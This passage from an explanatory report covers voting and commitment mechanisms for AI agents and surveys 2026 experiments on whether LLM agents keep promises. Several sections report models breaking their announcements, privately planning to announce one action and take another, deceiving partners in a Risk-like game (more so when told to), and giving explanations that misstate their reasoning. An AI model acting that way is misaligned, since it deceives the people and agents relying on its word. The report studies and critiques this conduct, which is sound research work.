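Permanently binding two agents to each other does more harm when a third could increase the total earnings. Suppose any two agents can earn 100, but all three can earn 120. A contract that permanently excludes agent 3 wastes 20. If agents 1 and 2 can change the contract by mutual consent, they can admit agent 3 and divide the money (55, 55, 10), which is better for everyone. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) finds that renegotiation always leads to a coalition that includes everyone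 if the players can keep bargaining after they carry out an agreement. The original pair may still keep most of the money because it signed first.

### Trading votes

Agents that vote on several proposals can also trade votes. An agent might give up its vote on a proposal it cares little about in return for another agent's vote on one that matters more to it. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that such trades can leave everyone worse off, even though each trade benefits both agents who make it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) presents Riker and Brams's example. Three agents vote by majority on six proposals, and the table shows what each agent gains or loses if a proposal passes.

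| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| **Agent 2** | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent 3** | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trades, every proposal passes by two votes to one and each agent gets 2. But agent 2 can give agent 3 its vote on X in exchange for agent 3's vote on Y. Each then has two votes against the proposal it most dislikes, so both proposals fail. The other pairs can make similar trades.

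| Latest trade | Proposals it defeats | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Agent 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, both traders gain 2 each and the third agent loses 6. Every agent makes two trades and is left out of one, so it loses 2 overall. If the third agent lost only 1 from each trade, everyone would gain overall. Vote trading can therefore help or harm a group, depending on how much those outside each deal lose. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that it can also leave everyone worse off when proposals need unanimous support.

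The trades in this example are binding because the agents hand over their actual votes, and the harm depends on that. If the agents only promised to vote against proposals they liked, and then voted on everything at once, each would do better by breaking its promises, so all six proposals would pass and everyone would get 2. The agents could also agree in advance not to trade, but that agreement would have to be binding too, because any pair would gain by breaking it.

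James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that vote trading would solve the problem of cycles in majority voting. Casella and Macé explain that trading cannot solve it by finding a majority favourite that ordinary voting misses. If the value of each proposal does not depend on which others pass, the only set of results that could beat every other set by majority is the one that voting produces without trades. Casella and Macé see more promise in letting each voter move its own votes between decisions without trading.

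### Voters that can copy themselves

Software makes it easy to break another assumption, that each agent votes once. If one agent prefers A and two prefer B, the first can register two extra copies of itself and win by three votes to two. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by voting under extra identities.

Some voting rules are false-name-proof, meaning that an agent gains nothing by voting through copies of itself, but these rules ignore most of what voters want. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, studied a rule for two options that picks an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin. Copies don't help under this rule, because one vote is enough to force the coin toss and extra votes can't cancel anyone else's. But if 100 agents prefer A and one prefers B, each option still has an even chance. According to Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in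 *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, no false-name-proof rule that treats both options alike comes closer to majority voting. With more than two options, the best such rule picks two at random and applies the two-option rule to them.

A group can avoid the coin toss by favouring one option, for instance by keeping the current arrangement unless every vote is for change. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that no rule can treat all options alike if voters must never gain by voting several times or by staying away. Requiring unanimity for change protects a group from agents that use copies of themselves to cast extra votes, but it also lets one agent block what 100 others want.

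Charging for extra votes works much better. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, an agent gets a payoff of 1 if its preferred option wins and can cast one vote free. If each extra vote costs 0.15, the rule can let the leading option win with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.15 for every vote in its lead, up to 1. An extra vote then raises an agent's chance of winning by at most 0.15, so its expected benefit never exceeds its cost. An option that leads by four or more votes is certain to win. Close results are rare in large groups, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

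Binding contracts undermine this remedy. Suppose two agents prefer A and two prefer B. If A's supporters each buy an extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and each supporter gains 0.3 for a payment of 0.15. Each would only break even on its own extra vote, but the contract also gives it the benefit of the other's. A rule that resists such groups must give extra votes less weight as groups grow. With a price of 0.1 and an electorate split between one third and two thirds, the best such rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 per cent of the time in very large groups.

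Rules with payments can also fail when one bidder poses as several. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, a seller offers two items to two bidders who each want only the pair. The first values the pair at 100 and the second at 80. As in a second-price auction, each winner pays the smallest amount it could have bid and still won. If the second bidder opens two accounts and bids 80 for one item through each, it wins both items and pays 20 for each, even though the first bidder values them more.

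Whether an agent can gain votes by copying itself depends on the cost of getting another identity accepted, which may be far higher than the cost of running another copy. Puzzles designed to keep out programs can't prevent this, because the legitimate voters are programs too. Giving one vote to each registered principal would work better, as long as registering a new company costs more than a vote is worth. Weighting votes by money deposited also resists copying, since splitting a deposit among ten copies doesn't change its total weight, but it gives the richest principals the most power.

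Agents can copy options as well. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and each gets 26 per cent, the Indian restaurant wins. Some voting rules prevent this, but the Borda count does not. Some standard methods for training AI systems on human preferences implicitly use the Borda count.

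### Four ways to approve a shared commitment

Groups also differ in how much power they give to members who object. Suppose the three agents can bind themselves to one of three plans. The table gives their payoffs, and each agent gets 0 if the group adopts none.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan P** | 50 | 50 | 5 | 105 | 12,500 |
| **Plan Q** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 27,000 |
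| **Plan R** | 108 | 10 | 2 | 120 | 2,160 |

Plan P beats each of the other two plans in a majority vote. A utilitarian rule maximizes the total payoff and picks R. Nash's bargaining rule, extended to three agents, maximizes the product of their gains over no agreement and picks Q. Unanimity allows any of the three plans, since every agent prefers each of them to no agreement.

| Rule | Choice | Who can block a plan | How an agent can get its way |
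|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanimity** | Any plan, or none | Every agent | Binding itself to reject the other plans |
| **Majority** | P | Any two agents | Finding a partner first |
| **Utilitarian** | R | Nobody | Exaggerating its gains and losses |
| **Nash product** | Q | An agent that the plan would leave worse off than no agreement | Making failure worse for the others |

Under unanimity, agent 1 can bind itself to accept only R. The other two then do better accepting R than getting nothing. But if agent 3 has already bound itself to accept only Q, no plan can pass, as when both sides demand 60 in the bargaining game.

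Threats can change which plan Nash's rule picks. Suppose agent 1 can commit to filing a lawsuit if the agents fail to agree, which would cost it 10 and each of the others 25. The product of the agents' gains over this worse outcome is about 135,000 for P, 121,000 for Q and 112,000 for R. The rule now picks P, and agent 1 gets 50 instead of 30. The threat would not change the majority or utilitarian choice among the three plans, because those rules ignore what happens without an agreement. That protection lasts only while outvoted agents remain bound, because if they can leave, the group must again consider what each would get on its own.

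The utilitarian rule is easier to exploit by lying. If agent 3 reports ten times its true payoffs, Q has the highest total and agent 3 gets 30 instead of 2. The same lie has no effect under Nash's rule because it multiplies every product by ten. The utilitarian rule can also impose a plan that ruins one agent if the others gain enough, so agents may refuse to join a group that uses it.

A group can give its minorities some protection without giving every member a veto over every option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should consider acceptable. One of its rules gives a minority veto power in proportion to its size. Three voters out of ten can block an option if all three disapprove of it and more than 70 per cent of the options are ones that all three prefer to it. A variant also takes into account how many voters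 approve of the options the minority wants to block.

This protection could weaken if agents can add options freely. An agent could fill the list with plans the minority likes even less than the plan the agent wants. The agent's plan would then no longer be near the bottom of the minority's ranking, and the minority could not block it. To prevent this, the group would need to limit who can add options.

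### Whose preferences count?

All these rules depend on who has a vote. If three companies' agents unanimously approve night deliveries, the plan is a Pareto improvement for the companies, but people who live beside the warehouse may lose sleep.

If every agent has a vote, a company can gain votes by running more agents. Giving each principal one vote removes that advantage, but a company with little at stake then counts as much as one whose business depends on the decision. A principal can also make its agent's preferences stronger than its own, which would help the principal under a utilitarian rule.

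Conitzer and colleagues argue that the preferences of everyone an AI system affects should ideally count. Since developers cannot consult everybody, they could select a representative sample, or people could elect representatives or pass their votes to others. Small children and animals might need someone to speak for them. Equal votes are the usual democratic standard, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether to give more weight to experts, or less to people who merely repeat one another's views.

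Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, would also give the wider public a say throughout an AI system's development, starting with whether to build it at all. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages than at others, but want a democratic process to set those weights, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override everyone else. The council would still need a voting rule, and the same impossibility theorems would apply when it had more than two options.

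One way to include outsiders is to give them an agent. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose a travel recommendation system in which separate LLM agents represent travellers, businesses and third parties such as local residents. Each agent ranks possible recommendations, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Forster and colleagues warn that open discussion between agents can favour those that speak first or more fluently. They would also hide each agent's instructions from the other agents, because seeing each other's preferences can encourage strategic voting.

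The design is untested, and a vote may not be enough to protect residents. If the agents for travellers and businesses always agree, they will always outvote the residents' agent under majority rule. A veto would protect the residents but would let their agent demand concessions on unrelated matters. The agent must also know what the residents want, and they may disagree among themselves.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could act as voters, with each principle used to rank an AI system's possible responses. People would still have to choose the principles, perhaps in an earlier vote.

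Groups that disagree strongly could instead build separate AI systems, so that a minority would not have to live with the majority's choice. But those systems might come into conflict, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid having several AI systems with competing goals. With a single system, however, everyone would have to agree on what it should do.

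## Whether AI agents keep promises that do not bind them: experiments

People often keep promises that nobody enforces. In an experiment published by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg in 2006, one player decided whether to trust another. The trusted player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44 per cent of trusted players chose the $10. When they could write to the first player beforehand, 67 per cent did, although the payoffs were the same. Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of experiments on cooperation found that written messages raised cooperation by about half a standard deviation, and face-to-face discussion raised it by more than one standard deviation.

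Language models have no money to lose and may not feel guilt. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they still do what they said they would.

### Announcements that the models did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen3 models. Each model played six games for three to five players.

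| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and the diners split the bill equally |
| **El Farol Bar** | Go or stay at home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go, and −5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0 |
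| **Tragedy of the Commons** | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, unless the total exceeds 3 per player, when all get 0 |
| **Public Goods** | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The group shares 1.5 times the total contribution equally, and players keep what they did not contribute |
| **Weakest Link** | Effort from 0 to 5 | Each player gets 3 times the lowest effort, minus 2 times its own |

The researchers gave the model a prompt containing the rules, an instruction to maximize its payout, and every player's announcement. The model then chose its action in private. The other players existed only as announcements in the prompt. The researchers assigned every announcement, including the model's own, so that they could test every distinct combination.

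On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and varied little with group size. Shi and colleagues sorted these deviations by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming that every other agent did as announced.

| Class of deviation | Own payoff | Group | How often models chose it when they could |
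|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

"Win-win" overstates the benefit to the others, who need not gain anything. Suppose that in the Weakest Link one player announces an effort of 5 and another announces 2. The first can drop to 2 and save itself 6 without reducing anyone's reward. "Sabotaging" can be too harsh, because it includes gambles that would fail if the others did as they announced. For example, a player that withdraws its offer to volunteer may be hoping that somebody else will volunteer.

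### Is it a promise if someone else made it?

In one fishing scenario, the model is assigned to announce that it will catch 2 fish, and two other players announce 4 each. The total would be 10, one more than the lake can sustain, so everyone would end up with nothing if the model kept to its announcement. If it catches 1 fish instead, the total stays within the limit, but the study still counts this as a lie.

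Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities. They argue that a model that abandons an assigned announcement would probably also abandon one it chose itself. This is doubtful, since people may keep a promise partly because they chose to make it.

The assignment also affects how to read the 56.6 per cent. A model that ignored its announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the games with two actions, and one time in six in the others. It would therefore deviate in 66.7 per cent of scenarios on average, which is GPT-5-mini's rate. Most models deviated less often than this, so the announcements influenced them, but only weakly. Models could also differ greatly within a single game. In Public Goods with three players, GPT-5 contributed nothing whatever it had announced, while Qwen3-30B kept to every announcement.

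Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to review the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. In 10,132 of them, or 49.6 per cent, the reasoning did not mention the announcement. The paper's abstract attributes this lack of stated awareness to most of the models, but such cases made up a majority of deviations for only three of the nine: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B.

If a model doesn't mention the announcement, that is weak evidence that it overlooked it, because the prompt stated the announcement and asked for only brief reasoning. Models' explanations can also be unreliable. In one fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of 0 to encourage the others to catch more, although the researchers had chosen that announcement.

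### Announcements of their own

A second study by the same group, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds, and every round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately stated what it planned to do and what it planned to announce.
2. The agents made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
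3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done, and they rated one another's trustworthiness. These ratings went into the next round's prompt. The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and produced about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

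| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| **Public Goods** | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| **Weakest Link** | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model is consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude's rate ranges from 0 to 61.9 per cent, GPT-5.2's from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent and Llama's from 10.1 to 98.6 per cent. A buyer could not use a model's behaviour in one of these games to predict its behaviour in another.

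In about 79 per cent of the broken announcements across these groups, the agent had already planned privately to announce one action and take another. The share was 93 per cent for Llama, 74 per cent for Claude and 65 per cent for GPT-5.2. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, because it contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say.

Unplanned deviations can be reasonable. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that offers to volunteer may later hear others offer too and decide that it is no longer needed. But if every agent reasons this way, the group can end up with no volunteer. GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its deviations in this game, and its average payoff was −0.73.

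### Broken announcements and good outcomes

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements almost equally often, with opposite results. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 and lowers the payoff of each of the other four by 1.2. Ordering the expensive dish is therefore the dominant action, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

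The GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one, so they got 2 each. The Llama agents usually announced the *expensive* dish and ordered the cheap one. They got an average of 2.99, almost the best outcome for the group, even though they broke their word nearly every time. Their average trust score for one another was only 1.07 out of 5, apparently because they rated each other on whether they did what they said, regardless of how helpful their actions were.

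By contrast, after the first round, Claude's agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive dish, and then ordered it. Their announcements became much more accurate, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

Public Goods shows the same difference over time. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. By then, the GPT-5.2 agents were earning 5.03 each, barely more than the 5 they would get if nobody contributed. The Claude agents were earning 6.07 out of a possible 7.5. GPT-5.2 had mostly learned to announce truthfully that it would not contribute, while Claude had learned to cooperate to some extent.

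Talk worked best where theory suggests it should. In the Weakest Link, an agent that expects everyone else to choose an effort of 5 does best by choosing 5 too, so announcing 5 is self-committing. Claude's agents announced 5 and kept their word in every round, earning the maximum of 5 each. GPT-5.2 kept about 85 per cent of its announcements in this game but earned an average of only 0.62.

### When different models meet

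Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close. They were wider when the Llama agent heard everyone else's announcements before making its own.

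GPT-5.2 and Claude had no such trouble with each other. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, but everyone still earned 2.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when those agents say they will do so, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

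A simpler explanation may be that Llama often orders the cheap dish, whatever the other agents announce. The payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered it about half the time among the Claude agents, and agents in all-Llama groups ordered it even when the others announced the expensive one. Neither explanation easily accounts for why two Llama agents earned 4.38 each when they joined three GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 1.53 each.

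One model can earn much more than another without exploiting it. In the El Farol game, a Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced first earned 7.40 per round, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. But all-Llama groups also earned almost nothing because they nearly always stayed at home, so Claude took an opportunity that the Llama agents would have left unused.

When companies' agents deal with one another, two agents may use the same words but expect different conduct. Shi and colleagues leave open whether explicit instructions about what an announcement means would solve this problem.

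### Steadier play is not the same as honesty

Lorè and colleagues found that non-binding messages make small models switch actions less often, which seems at first to contradict these results. They studied pairs of agents in ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B.

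The payoffs were the same with and without messages, and the agents did not know how many rounds they would play. Lorè and colleagues also described each game in six ways, for example as a business or an international dispute. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. They increased it in five, all with social or team descriptions.

Most of the reduction came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched actions in more than 90 per cent of rounds, even in Harmony, where cooperating was always the better choice. Messages reduced their switching by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

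To test whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text in place of the partner's latest message. They then calculated how likely the model was to switch, compared with a prompt that contained no message:

| Text in the prompt | Change for Qwen | Change for Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| **The partner's real message** | −12.9 points | −4.4 points |
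| **Irrelevant text** | −7.4 points | −4.8 points |
| **Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message** | +8.2 points | +0.5 points |

Qwen therefore responded to what its partner said. Irrelevant text steadied Falcon about as well as a real message did. The latest message had little immediate effect on Gemma or Granite. Granite's large reduction over whole games may have come from earlier messages or from the messages Granite itself sent.

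The models' responses to messages also depended on what the partner had recently done. If Gemma's partner had just cooperated, Gemma was more likely to switch after a selfish message than after a cooperative one, and the reverse was true if the partner had just defected.

These findings are compatible with frequent promise-breaking, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their actions, not whether they did what they had said. An agent that promises to cooperate but defects in every round counts as perfectly steady, and GPT-5.2 came close to this in the Diner's Dilemma. Messages still raised the share of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and increased average payoffs, so non-binding talk can help even when it does not reliably predict what a particular agent will do next.

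### Attack and conquest

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave two agents a repeated choice between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either attacked. The payoffs were ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games under each set of conditions.

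The share of games that ended in war fell from 65 per cent without messages to 42.5 per cent when agents could send public messages. Chupilkin attributes the difference to signalling and reciprocity. In one message, a GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

But the agents chose their first action before they could read any messages, and almost all the wars began in that first round. The table gives the number of games in each condition.

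| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Games played** | 80 | 80 |
| **War in the first round** | 51 | 33 |
| **War in a later round** | 1 | 1 |
| **No war** | 28 | 46 |

The messages cannot explain the drop, because it happened before any agent read one. Perhaps the agents held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the instructions about messages made the game seem more cooperative. Games that were peaceful in the first round nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents keep their promises.

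*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using a four-player version of the conquest board game Risk. Each player had a secret goal of capturing two regions. Players could negotiate in private, but the rules did not enforce their deals. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and some weaker models. Forty people from the researchers' university also played a total of 82 games, with one person facing three AI opponents in each game.

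From the same starting positions, people kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements and the AI agents as a group kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 per cent, which was significantly more than people did. Only the comparison with Gemini supports the abstract's claim that people are significantly less reliable than AI agents.

A player can mislead a partner about its goals and still keep the agreement they make. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the AI agents as a group.

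O'Neill and colleagues also changed the instructions or options of one agent at a time:

| Change to the agent | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| **Cannot negotiate** | 12.3% | – |
| **Told to deal with only one opponent** | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| **Told to deceive when necessary** | 32.7% | 62.2% |

An agent that could not negotiate won far less often, so non-binding deals were valuable. Agents that dealt with a single partner kept more of their agreements, as the theory of repeated dealings would suggest. They also seemed to win less often, but that could be chance. The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21 to 83 per cent, but reduced the share of agreements kept by only about 8 percentage points. Deception benefited the deceiver, and other agents did not punish it enough to cancel the benefit. They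 had little time to do so, because the first player to reach its goal won and reputations did not carry over to another game.

### What these games leave out

The most recent models in these results are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026) extends this kind of test to 30 rounds and gives agents hidden personas, but uses only Gemma-3-12B, a small model from 2025. Behaviour varies so much between models and games that the existing figures are a poor guide to how newer models will behave.

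The games also simplify the decision to break a promise. They give agents the exact payoff of each action, whereas a supplier's agent may not know how much a late delivery would cost the customer or how the customer would react. Real agreements can be ambiguous, so two honest agents may disagree about whether one of them has broken the agreement. Many of the games are textbook examples, so a model may repeat a solution it learned in training without considering its promise.

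The agents in both of Shi and colleagues' studies had no principals. Their prompts instructed them to maximize their payouts and did not mention keeping their word. A retailer that wanted to keep its suppliers would probably instruct its purchasing agent differently. Until someone tests the same models with an instruction to honour their announcements, it will be hard to tell how much of the promise-breaking comes from the models and how much from the goal they were given.

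## What changes when agents can bind themselves: experiments

Binding commitments should help agents that would otherwise break their promises, as long as the agents can work out what to commit to. Several experiments have tested this with language models and other learning agents. Software carries out each agreement automatically and at no cost, so the results show how well agents use binding commitments, but not how anyone would enforce them between real companies.

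### Six models and four ways to cooperate

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, uses four games in which players who follow their own interests end up with less than they could have had.

| Game | Choice | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Cooperate or defect, with the same payoffs as the supplier and the retailer | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Traveller's Dilemma** | Two sellers name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, and the dearer seller also loses 2 to the cheaper one | 5 each | 2 each |
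| **Trust Game** | An investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |
| **Public Goods** | Three players each keep 1 or contribute it. Contributions grow by half, and all three share them equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Their instructions were to maximize their own points. They played each game on its own and under four arrangements:

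- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see each new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can delegate their choice to a mediator, which sees how many have delegated and plays the same action for all of them.
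- **Contracts.** A contract attaches a payment to each action, which the player either receives from the others or pays to them. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then all of them voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties. The agents could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

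In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages combine all pairings of the six models. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a gradual switch by users to the models that earned the most. They could not do this for reputation, where partners keep changing.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods | Average | After selection |
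|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
| **Reputation, simple records** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

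Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Selection made this worse by driving out GPT-4o. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection reduced defection, because models that used these mechanisms badly earned less and lost their users. But the simulated users could choose only among six general-purpose models. A company might build an agent to exploit the others.

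### Why the same guarantee gave different results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller reputation system. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them, and the proof does not show how easily players will reach cooperation instead.

Contracts require the least guesswork about what other agents will do, because side payments can make cooperating the dominant action. In Public Goods, 94 per cent of the contracts that the models proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. No mediator can do this in the Traveller's Dilemma or the Trust Game.

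Under a reputation system, an agent has to judge a stranger from a short history and depends on later strangers to judge it fairly. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 per cent of the models' reasoning. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

Fuller records did worse on average here, although they should help players tell cheating from punishment. The evidence is weak. When Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the records and the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fuller records did better in two of the five settings.

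Some models also failed to use good arrangements. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Both GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains why contracts outperformed mediation. The gap closed once selection had removed the weaker models.

The ranking also depends on the game. Most of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from Public Goods, while repetition did best in the Trust Game. In a Stag Hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added as a check, agents averaged 4.96 points with simple reputation records and 4.33 with contracts.

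The comparison also favours contracts and mediation because agents could propose a plan and vote on it under those two arrangements, but could not communicate at all under repetition and reputation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the chance to coordinate rather than from binding. The scores apply only to the versions tested, and a reputation system with an agreed standard of good conduct might do much better.

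### Promises and contracts on a board

In CoopEval, players act at the same time, but many real agreements require one side to give something up first and rely on the other later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a board game. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and give up one chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and nothing otherwise.

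Players often need each other's colour, so they can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. These promises are not binding. Wyse and colleagues compared them with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before moving:

- **Coded terms.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns the agreement into structured data, and both players confirm it. Software then makes the payments, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
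- **Natural-language terms.** The players negotiate over the same things, but their conversation serves as the contract. The judge rereads it before each move and decides whether it covers that move.
- **Shared points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

Each of six models, prompted to be selfish, played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. In a second version of the game, players swapped chips immediately instead of promising to hand them over later. The table shows how often both players reached the goal.

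| | With promises to pay later | With immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 60% | 65% |
| **Coded terms** | 79% | 71% |
| **Natural-language terms** | 57% | 53% |
| **Shared points** | 62% | 66% |

Coded contracts helped by 19 percentage points in the first version and by 6 in the second. The smaller gain in the second makes sense, because agents swap immediately and have no promise to break. The benefit also varied by model. The next table covers only the version with promises.

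| | Promises broken without a contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, coded terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 94% | 26% | 68% |

The two models that kept most of their promises had little to gain from a contract. Qwen3-30B broke nearly all of its promises and gained the most. Llama 4 Scout is an exception, since it broke half its promises but gained nothing.

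Contracts also protected a model from an unreliable partner. On boards where both players needed help, GPT-4.1 averaged between 0 and 3 points against Qwen3-30B without a contract, depending on who moved first. With coded terms it averaged between 48 and 54.

### When one side does not need the other

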